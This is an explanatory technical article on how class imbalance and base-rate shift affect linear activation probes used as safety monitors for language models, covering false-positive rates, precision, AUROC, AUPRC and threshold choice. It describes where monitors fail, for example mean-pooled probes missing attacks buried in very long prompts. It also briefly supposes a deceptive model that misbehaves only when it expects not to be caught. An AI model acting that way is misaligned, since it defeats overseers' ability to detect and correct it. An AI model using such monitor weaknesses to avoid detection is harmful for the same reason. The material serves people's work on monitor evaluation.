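# Class imbalance and base-rate shift in linear probes: how the share of positives affects false alarms and detection metrics

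## What a probe measures and where the share of positives enters

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores the text being processed for some property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model's own answer is deceptive. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at a given layer. AI companies now also run them as monitors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind the probes that Google uses to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models. Probes are attractive as monitors because they need little extra computation, since the monitored model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that probes use six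 orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar quality.

Class imbalance means that one class is much rarer than the other in a dataset. Base-rate shift means that the share of positives differs between datasets, or between the laboratory and actual use. Safety monitors face both because the behaviour they look for is rare. Both affect some of the metrics people use to judge probes, and which metrics they affect depends on where in the process the imbalance occurs.

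### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each list. They chose layer 31 by cross-validation, while Kramár and colleagues simply took a layer halfway through the model they probed.

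A logistic-regression probe has one weight for each entry, collected in a weight vector w, and one further number b, the intercept. For an activation vector x it computes

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and then passes z through the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here z is the score as log-odds and p is the same score in the form of a probability. A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −3 gives 0.05. The sigmoid always rises with z, so both forms rank inputs in the same order. Many implementations first standardise each entry of x by its mean and spread in the training data, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does.

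Training adjusts the weights w and intercept b on labelled examples to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises each positive by −log p and each negative by −log(1 − p). The weights set a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an input lies along it. The intercept shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds, so it doesn't change the ranking.

The score p can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the inputs scored 0.8 should be positive. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained mostly gave scores below the observed frequencies, and their calibration varied considerably across datasets.

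A prompt has many tokens, but an operator wants one score per prompt, so a pooling rule combines the token scores. The simplest rules take the plain mean over all tokens, the highest token score, or the last token's score. A rolling-mean rule averages the scores in each short window of tokens and takes the highest average. Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more, and attention pooling uses a second learned vector to set the weights. Only the plain mean and the last-token rule keep the score a linear function of the activations. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax and the plain mean, and consistently poor results from the last token.

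The method of combining token scores into one score per prompt can greatly change a probe's error rates. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts and flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts. A linear probe trained in the same way, but scoring each prompt by the peak of a moving average over its tokens, missed 1.73% of the attacks and flagged 13.55% of the ordinary prompts. In a prompt of a million tokens, a few high-scoring tokens barely change the mean. They can raise the peak enough to flag an attack, but so can a few harmless tokens that happen to score high.

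### From a score to a flag

A monitor flags an input if its score is above a chosen threshold and lets it pass otherwise. Studies choose this threshold in different ways. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models, uses the conventional cutoff of p = 0.5. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* sets its threshold on out-of-fold scores, each of which comes from a probe that did not see that example in training. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, sets the threshold so that 2% of neutral turns raise an alarm.

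Suppose a probe scores twenty prompts, of which four are real attacks. The attacks score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Three of the sixteen harmless prompts score 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the other thirteen score below 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5 the outcomes are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (positive) | 3 true positives | 1 false negative | 4 |
| Harmless (negative) | 2 false positives | 14 true negatives | 16 |
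| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of positives that the monitor flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags, here 2 of 16, or 12.5%. Some papers report specificity, which is one minus the FPR, here 87.5%. Each of these rates uses a single row of the table.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, here 3 of 5, or 60%. It is calculated down a column, so it mixes the two classes. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that fall on the correct side of the threshold, also mixes them, and here it is 17 of 20, or 85%. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 80%. When positives are rarer, always guessing the more common class can score higher than a useful probe. For one model in *PRISM*, the probe's accuracy was 93.83%, while always guessing the more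 common class would have reached 99.92%. The probe was still useful, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right in each class) of 96.91%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counted as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

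AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative. The twenty prompts make 4 × 16 = 64 such pairs. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 win all sixteen of theirs, the attack at 0.60 wins fifteen, and the one at 0.30 wins thirteen and ties one. That makes 60.5 of 64, an AUROC of 0.945.

This is a convenient figure for comparing probes and a poor guide to how one will do as an alarm, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. The *AgentDecept* probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of positives when the threshold let through 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9% when the limit was 1%. Gao reports a starker case, a probe on a tool-using agent with an AUROC of 0.922 that detected none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. (38 is a small number, and Gao treats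 that test as too thin to settle anything.)

### Three ratios

Working with a probe involves datasets of positives and negatives at three stages, and each dataset has its own positive ratio, the share of its examples that are positive.

- **Training ratio.** It can shift all the scores up or down, and with them the number of inputs that clear a fixed cutoff such as 0.5.
- **Threshold-setting ratio.** It can change which threshold gets chosen, if the rule for choosing it pools errors on positives and negatives.
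- **Test ratio, or in actual use the base rate.** It can change precision, accuracy and the number of false alarms, but not the FPR or TPR of a finished probe with a fixed threshold.

These ratios need not resemble one another even within one project. The training data of Kramár and colleagues contained 1,969 attacks among 3,175 examples, or 62%. They chose thresholds on 483 attacks and 8,283 ordinary prompts, which is 5.5%. In live traffic attacks are rarer still. Their rule for choosing the threshold does not depend on the 5.5%, however, because it computes an error rate within each dataset and then weights those rates by hand: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts against 5 for missed attacks. They justify the weights by rarity. (The paper's wording is that "true negatives are very rare", which can only mean real attacks.)

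In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained some probes to detect spam using one to ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. They had no separate tuning set, and half of the test set was spam.

### Base-rate shift, and what it leaves out

Let y be the class of an input, x the input itself, p the distribution in the laboratory and q the distribution in use. Base-rate shift is the case where

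p(y) ≠ q(y), but p(x | y) = q(x | y).

Machine-learning papers usually use the term label shift when the share of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) lists prior probability shift and target shift as other names. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses medical diagnosis as an example. A disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same, and the assumption makes sense there because diseases cause symptoms. The same cough is then more likely to mean the disease, so p(y | x), the probability of the class given the input, changes even though p(x | y) does not. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes and p(y | x) stays fixed, as *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formally defines it.

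A frozen model produces the same activations for the same text, and a frozen probe gives those activations the same score. So if the distribution of harmless prompts stays the same, the distribution of their scores does too, however many attacks arrive alongside them.

A probe's false-positive rate (FPR) can change even when the share of positives stays the same, because the mix of inputs within the negative class can change. The mean-pooled linear probe of Kramár and colleagues flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts but 11.41% of hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that closely resemble positives, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach worked. If hard negatives make up a tenth of harmless traffic, the overall FPR is about 2.1%. If they make up half, it triples to about 6.2%. This is a change in p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within a class, so it is not base-rate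 shift.

In real traffic, the share of positives and the kinds of examples within each class can change at the same time. A burst of familiar attacks on top of the usual traffic comes close to a pure base-rate shift. If a group of security students starts sending homework questions, the kinds of negatives change.

### Balanced tests for rare targets

Researchers often balance datasets on purpose. McKenzie and colleagues built probes for "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could have serious consequences, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and social-media posts. They had GPT-4o label the examples, threw out the ambiguous ones, and subsampled the rest so that each development and test set was 50% high-stakes. Balancing makes sense because positives are hard to find and, for a given number of labels, an even split measures TPR and FPR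 about equally well. But a small balanced dataset has few negatives. One of the six test sets has 86 examples, so it has 43 negatives, and a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.3%.

The paper's best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. An appendix justifies this FPR as an acceptable burden on users, "such as 1% of samples being flagged". That figure is about right when positives are rare. At one positive per thousand inputs, the probe would flag 1.04% of traffic at the same threshold. But in the paper's own test sets, half the samples are positive. The probe flags 43% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, which is about 22% of all samples.

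Tyagi and Heimersheim also balance their test set, and say that this keeps their two metrics, AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR, from being skewed by the imbalance in training. But neither metric depends on the test ratio, apart from sampling noise, and a balanced test set cannot undo the effects of imbalanced training on the probe. They also suggest that examples of misaligned behaviour may be scarce because training has mostly removed it, or because a deceptive model misbehaves only rarely or only when it expects not to be caught. In the second case, a monitor would be badly needed, but there would be almost no examples to train it on.

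A detector can score well on ranking metrics and still produce mostly false alerts when positives are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector has an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks make up 2% of the total and the threshold is meant to catch 80% of them, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Operators seldom know their base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

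Class imbalance in the training data can change a probe's false-positive rate, but imbalance in the test set alone does not. People often describe both cases by saying that imbalance "changes the false-positive rate". If a probe with a cutoff of 0.5 is retrained on 5% positives instead of 50%, its scores will generally drop, so fewer harmless inputs will clear the cutoff and the false-positive rate will fall. If the probe and its cutoff are unchanged and nine in ten positives are removed from the test set, the false-positive rate stays the same, because every negative is still there with the same score.

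## Which metrics change when only the test ratio changes

Replacing each harmless prompt in the earlier example (four attacks and sixteen harmless prompts) with ten copies of itself lowers the share of attacks from 20% to 2.4% and changes nothing else about the data. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe still flags 12.5% of harmless prompts (20 of 160) and 75% of attacks (3 of 4). Precision falls from 60% to 13% because only 3 of the 23 flagged prompts are attacks, compared with 3 of 5 before.

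### Metrics that stay the same

Let s(x) be the score that a frozen probe gives input x, and t the threshold. In the laboratory the false-positive rate is

FPR = Σ p(x | y = 0), summed over every input x with s(x) > t.

The probe and threshold are unchanged in use, so the FPR is a sum over the same inputs, with q(x | y = 0) in place of p(x | y = 0). Under base-rate shift these two distributions are equal by definition, so the FPR stays the same. The same argument with y = 1 shows that the TPR also stays the same. Neither rate depends on the positive ratio, written π from here on.

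Any metric computed only from TPR and FPR is just as stable. Balanced accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, and the less common G-mean is the square root of TPR × (1 − FPR). The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, so its points also stay the same. AUROC measures how often a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so it doesn't depend on how many of each the dataset contains. The enlarged set of prompts has 640 positive-negative pairs instead of 64. The attack scores higher in 605 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is still 0.945.

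Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated scores from three classifiers for sets of 10,000 examples, with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Over 1,000 repetitions per classifier, each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant across the ratios, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. The simulation keeps the score distribution of each class fixed, so it illustrates the algebra but isn't independent evidence for it.

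The TPR and FPR measured on a single test set will still differ from their true values by chance, by an amount that depends on the number of examples in each class. A rate r measured on n examples has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). Suppose a probe has a true TPR of 90% and a true FPR of 1%. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the TPR and 0.4 for the FPR. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, it is 9.5 points for the TPR and 0.3 for the FPR. Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally, so its standard error grows from 0.7 points to 4.7. AUROC also gets noisier when one class is very small.

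### Metrics that move

Suppose N inputs arrive, of which πN are positive. The probe flags TPR·πN positives and FPR·(1 − π)N negatives. Precision is the number of flagged positives divided by the number of all flagged inputs, and N cancels:

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

Dividing flagged positives by flagged negatives gives an equivalent form in odds, which is easier to use in one's head:

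precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

When a probe has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that an input is positive by 90. If one input in 91 is positive, the odds start at 1 to 90, so a flag is right half the time. The table shows this probe at four base rates. F1 and the Matthews correlation are explained below.

| Base rate π | Precision | False alarms per true alarm | F1 | Matthews correlation | Accuracy | Accuracy of a probe that never fires |
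|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 94.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 98.91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 98.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 99.00% | 99.99% |

Accuracy equals TPR·π + (1 − FPR)·(1 − π), the average of the success rates in the two classes, weighted by class size. As positives become rarer, it approaches 1 − FPR however many positives the probe catches, so it can rise while precision collapses. A probe that never fires has an accuracy of 1 − π, so at a base rate of 0.1% it scores 99.9% and can beat a probe that catches nine attacks in ten. A probe is more accurate than one that never fires only if TPR·π is greater than FPR·(1 − π), which means its precision is above 50%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies directly across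 samples with different shares of positives is generally not meaningful.

Accuracy can also stay the same by coincidence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare a dataset of 10 positives and 10 negatives with one of 5 positives and 15 negatives, and list accuracy among the measures that don't change. It is 0.6 on both datasets only because their example classifier gets 60% of each class right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two classes, so when those are equal, changing the class ratio has no effect. Precision in the same example falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

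F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two. In terms of the rates,

F1 = 2·TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π) + π).

When precision is tiny, F1 is at most about twice the precision, however good the recall.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true label and the flag, with both coded as 0 or 1. If f is the share of all inputs that the probe flags, f = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π), then

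MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √( π(1 − π) / (f(1 − f)) ).

The Matthews correlation depends on π, through both the numerator and f, even though it uses all four cells of the confusion table and a probe that flags at random scores about zero at any base rate. In simulations by Richardson and colleagues, F1 and the Matthews correlation changed with the class ratio, but the G-mean did not. *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* describes the Matthews correlation as "generally regarded as a balanced measure" and uses it on imbalanced test sets.

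Average precision needs no threshold. It averages the precision measured at each positive's score, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). In the original twenty prompts, precision is 1 at the two highest-scoring attacks, 3/4 at the third and 4/7 at the last, for an average of 0.83. With ten copies of each harmless prompt, the last two values become 3/13 and 4/34, and the average drops to 0.59. The baseline also changes with the test ratio, because a probe that scores at random has an expected average precision of about π. Saito and Rehmsmeier give this baseline as 0.5 for balanced data and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives.

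Calibration also depends on the test ratio. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples that differ by a base-rate shift.

### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's error rates alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

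Axelsson then applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. A detector that catches every intrusion with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same FPR, its precision is 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion.

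The odds formula shows why the FPR matters so much more here. Raising the TPR from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 1.4, while cutting the FPR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies them by 100. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions. He recommended judging the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect rather than the number of harmless events.

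When intrusions are this rare, if the detector raises no alarm, there is almost always no intrusion. That is true even of a detector that never fires, so it is little evidence that the detector works.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A few others came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted how far their results would generalise.

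Axelsson also assumed that a security officer could cope with about half of all alarms being false. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he looked to research on power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting the alarm by that point. His base rate was an assumption too, and he noted that it was unsettled what to count as one event. The same choice arises for probes. If an attack takes up one message in a long conversation, the base rate is lower per message than per conversation, and the FPR will usually differ too.

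### ROC curves or precision-recall curves

The ROC curve does not change with the share of positives. When positives are rare, a detector with an excellent-looking curve can therefore still raise mostly false alarms. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the ROC curve.

The case against ROC curves often starts from *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, where Davis and Goadrich (2006) wrote that they can give "an overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other. They reasoned that with very many negatives, a large increase in false positives raises the FPR only slightly. Precision reflects the increase because it compares false positives with true positives.

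Most of their paper, however, is about how closely the two curves are related. For a fixed dataset, every point on one curve with non-zero recall corresponds to exactly one point on the other. They also proved that if one detector's curve is at or above another's everywhere in one plot, the same is true in the other. So for a known π, the two curves contain the same information.

The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can rank two detectors in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which detector I has a lower AUROC than detector II (0.813 versus 0.875) but a much higher AUPRC (0.514 versus 0.038). Detector I puts more than half of the positives near the very top of its ranking, which raises its AUPRC a lot, but it ranks the remaining positives less well than detector II does.

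Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which placed more of its positives at the top of the ranking. The other reached a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, that means 500 true alarms and 160 false ones. If the number of negatives rises to 10,000, the same point on the ROC curve means 500 true alarms and 1,600 false ones.

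They also re-tested five tools that search for microRNA genes, on data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The tool with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054, and a different tool had the best AUPRC, 0.106. A tool can therefore have a fairly high AUROC but very poor precision, and the choice of metric can change which tool ranks first. These results don't show that the AUROC was wrong. One of the tools had an AUROC of 0.992 on an easier dataset and 0.772 on this one. A change in the share of positives cannot explain that drop, so the examples must have been harder to tell apart.

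Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides no information, because anyone who knows π can calculate precision from its coordinates. In their simulation, one point on the curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with one positive per nine negatives and 0.39 with one per 99. They tried to remove the effect of class imbalance from AUPRC by subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling. None of these adjustments worked, because the effect of the class ratio depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. To address Saito and Rehmsmeier's worry about the top of the ranking, they suggest measuring the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve. With a limit of 10% FPR, this partial area distinguished a classifier that ranked well at the top from one that ranked poorly there, and it stayed constant across class ratios.

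McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attack the general claim that AUPRC is the better metric for comparing models when positives are rare. They write both areas as averages over thresholds t, where each t is the score of a random positive:

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[ FPR(t) / Pr(S > t) ]

Here S is the score of a random input from the whole dataset, so Pr(S > t) is the share of inputs that score above t. This share is small when t is high, so dividing by it gives more weight to false positives at the top of the ranking, whereas AUROC weights all false positives equally.

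The twenty prompts illustrate the difference if we change the lowest attack score from 0.30 to 0.31 to avoid a tie. The probe then ranks a harmless prompt at 0.70 just above an attack at 0.60, and a harmless prompt at 0.55 just above the attack at 0.31. Swapping either pair into the right order raises AUROC by 1/64, but average precision rises by 0.063 for the higher pair and 0.033 for the lower pair. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. They conclude that the choice between the metrics should depend on which mistakes matter in the application, not on class imbalance alone.

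Because AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, it can favour groups with higher base rates when a dataset mixes groups. In simulations with one group at 5% positives and another at 1%, selecting improvements by AUPRC favoured the 5% group. In the more realistic simulation, the AUROC of the 1% group got worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. If a probe is meant to catch several kinds of misuse, selecting it by AUPRC could similarly favour the most common kind.

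McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better summary than the area under the ROC curve when classes are imbalanced, 167 of them without a citation. The others most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who had argued only that the precision-recall curve itself is more informative under imbalance.

If a probe's test data have the same class ratio as the population, as Saito and Rehmsmeier say they ideally should, the precision-recall curve shows what an operator would see. A precision-recall curve from a balanced test set gives precision at a base rate of 50%, so it overstates the precision an operator would see when positives are rarer in the population. The ROC curve from the same balanced set can be converted to any base rate.

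McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed positives do serious harm, arguing that operators will then choose a low threshold. But a monitor for rare attacks may need a high threshold even when misses are harmful, because reviewers can read only so many false alarms. The relevant metric is then the TPR at a very low FPR, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures.

### Restating precision for a real base rate

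To convert a result from a balanced test set, one fixes the threshold, measures TPR and FPR at that threshold, and puts them into the precision formula with the base rate expected in use. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe has a TPR of 43% at an FPR of 1%, which gives a precision of 97.7% on a balanced test set and 4.1% if one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes.

Some papers report only precision and the positive ratio of the test set, π₀. The odds form still allows the conversion, because TPR / FPR cancels:

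new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

The last bracket is 1 for a balanced test set. A precision of 98.9% corresponds to odds of about 90 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, those odds become 90/999, or 0.09 to 1, which gives the 8.3% precision in the table.

Average precision uses many thresholds, so it is easier to reweight the test examples. Flores and colleagues use this method to estimate performance at a different prevalence. If the test set has prevalence π₀ and the new prevalence is π, each positive gets the weight π/π₀ and each negative gets (1 − π)/(1 − π₀). When prevalence goes from 50% to 0.1%, each positive has weight 0.002 and each negative has weight 1.998. Copying the harmless prompts ten times was the same method with whole-number weights.

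All of these conversions assume that p(x | y) is the same in the test set and in use. The test positives must resemble real positives, and the test negatives must resemble real traffic, including its share of hard negatives. Resampling a test set cannot check this assumption, because every sample draws its positives and negatives from the same pool. González and colleagues describe a common procedure of this kind, which draws samples with 0%, 5%, 10%, up to 100% positives. Critics object that some of these ratios are unrealistic. Some researchers instead split dated examples into successive periods, so that the class ratio varies naturally, but suitable datasets are scarce.

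The conversion also magnifies sampling error in the FPR. Suppose a balanced test has 500 negatives and the probe flags 5 of them. The measured FPR is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the TPR is 90%, that interval corresponds to a precision of 97.5% to 99.6% on the balanced set, but about 4% to 22% at a base rate of 0.1%. Even if the probe had flagged no negatives, its true FPR could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would give a precision of 13% at that base rate.

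## How the training ratio moves the cutoff at 0.5

Retraining a probe with a different share of positives usually shifts its scores. For an idealised probe, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the shift.

### Bayes' rule and the intercept

Let π now stand for the positive ratio of the training data. Among training examples with activations x, the expected share of positives is

p(y = 1 | x) = π·p(x | y = 1) / [ π·p(x | y = 1) + (1 − π)·p(x | y = 0) ]

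The expected share of negatives has the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other. Taking natural logarithms gives

log [ p(y = 1 | x) / p(y = 0 | x) ] = log [ p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0) ] + log [ π / (1 − π) ]

The left side is the log-odds that a logistic probe learns to estimate. The first term on the right, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how much more common x is among positives than among negatives, and doesn't depend on how many of each the dataset contains. The last term, the log of the training odds, is the same for every input. It is 0 for balanced data, −2.20 at 10% positives and −4.60 at 1%.

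A logistic probe computes w·x + b. It is well specified if the log-likelihood ratio is itself a linear function of the activations, w·x + c. With enough training data the probe then learns those weights and the intercept

b = c + log [ π / (1 − π) ]

So a change in the training ratio moves the intercept and leaves the direction alone.

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the same shift for a researcher who discards part of a dataset. If she keeps each positive with probability a₁ and each negative with probability a₀, the log-odds rise by log(a₁/a₀) for every input. Keeping all the positives and one negative in ten adds 2.30 to the log-odds. Epidemiologists have long used this result when they recruit similar numbers of patients and healthy people. They fit a logistic regression and subtract log(a₁/a₀) from its intercept. *Surprise sampling* (2020) credits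 Anderson (1972) and Prentice and Pyke (1979) with showing that this correction works when the logistic model is correctly specified.

Suppose the probe that scored the twenty prompts earlier was trained on balanced data. Retraining it on 10% positives would divide every prompt's odds by nine. The odds for the attack at 0.95 would fall from 19 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1, which is a score of 0.68. The attack at 0.80 would fall to 0.31, and the highest harmless prompt would fall from 0.70 to 0.21. At the same 0.5 cutoff, the probe would catch one of the four attacks instead of three, and false alarms would drop from two to zero. The AUROC would still be 0.945 because the order of the prompts doesn't change.

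### One cutoff, four training ratios

A smooth example shows the effect more fully. Let u be an input's position along the probe's direction, before the intercept comes in. Negatives follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on 0 and positives follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then 2u − 2, which is linear, so the probe is well specified and its score is

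z = 2u − 2 + log [ π / (1 − π) ]

A cutoff of p = 0.5 is the same as z = 0. Solving for u gives a cutoff of u = 1 − ½·log [ π / (1 − π) ]. The FPR and TPR are the areas under the negative and positive curves, respectively, above that cutoff.

| Training ratio | Log training odds | Cutoff on u | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +2.20 | −0.10 | 53.9% | 98.2% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.92 |
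| 10% | −2.20 | 2.10 | 1.8% | 46.1% | 0.92 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 9.7% | 0.92 |

The FPR falls about a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but the AUROC is the same in all four rows because the probes rank every pair of inputs identically. The probes differ only in where a score of 0.5 lies along their shared direction.

The share of positives in the training data changes the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold because the threshold is fixed only on the probability scale. The corresponding cutoff on the probe's raw score moves with the training ratio.

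When a well-specified probe is trained on data with a share π of positives, its 0.5 cutoff flags the same inputs as a cutoff of 1 − π on a probe trained on balanced data. Retraining a balanced probe on 10% positives therefore has the same effect as raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, and retraining it on 1% has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.99.

The low TPR in the last row is expected and doesn't mean that training went wrong. When a probe's probabilities are correct, a cutoff of 0.5 gives the fewest errors in a population with the same share of positives as the training data. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 of them positive, the probe in the last row makes about 95 errors, nearly all missed positives. The probe trained on balanced data would make about 1,590, nearly all false alarms. But this count weights a missed attack and a false alarm equally, which few operators of a safety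 monitor would accept.

The size of the effect also depends on how well the probe separates the classes. If the two curves are d standard deviations apart, the cutoff lies d/2 − (1/d)·log [ π / (1 − π) ] standard deviations above the negative mean, so the same change in ratio moves the cutoff further when d is small. At d = 4 (AUROC 0.998), going from 50% to 1% positives lowers the TPR from 97.7% to 80.3% and the FPR from 2.3% to 0.08%. At d = 1 (AUROC 0.76), the same change lowers the TPR from 69% to 0.002%, so the probe almost never flags anything. A developer who looked only at the flags might conclude that the weak probe had learned nothing, although it ranks examples as well as before.

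Experiments that report only AUROC cannot detect these effects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets at 19 positive ratios from 5% to 95%, gave each test set the same ratio as its training set, and scored the probes by AUROC. That design suited the paper's purpose of comparing probing methods, but it would give the same AUROC, 0.92, for all four probes in the table.

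### A threshold copied to a retrained probe

Suppose an operator takes the balanced probe from the table and sets its threshold for an FPR of 1%. This puts the threshold at u = 2.33, or a score of 0.934, where the probe catches 37% of positives. Later the team collects more ordinary traffic and retrains the probe on 10% positives. If the monitoring code still uses 0.934 as the threshold, the FPR drops to 0.03% and the TPR to 7.7%, even though the probe ranks examples as well as before.

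If the new training set is instead 90% positive, perhaps because the team added a large batch of synthetic attacks, the same threshold of 0.934 gives an FPR of 11%, eleven times the rate the operator planned for.

The same threshold can give a different false positive rate (FPR) after a probe is retrained with a different share of positives. In the idealised case, the scores shift by a known constant, which one can subtract after training. Real probes don't follow the formula exactly, so subtracting the constant may not restore the old FPR.

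### When the direction changes too

Linear probes are usually misspecified, meaning that the true log-likelihood ratio is not a linear function of the activations. Fithian and Hastie point out that a model with 1,000 features has 500,500 possible quadratic terms, and that adding all of them would still leave out the cubic terms.

When no linear formula fits the log-odds everywhere, the fit is a compromise that depends on the training ratio. Logistic regression is fitted to make the probabilities right on average. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Fithian and Hastie conclude that errors in the log-odds matter most to the fit at inputs whose true probability is near 0.5. Which inputs those are depends on the share of positives. With balanced training data, they are the ambiguous ones.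 When positives are very rare, even an ambiguous input is probably negative, so the inputs near 0.5 are those that look strongly positive.

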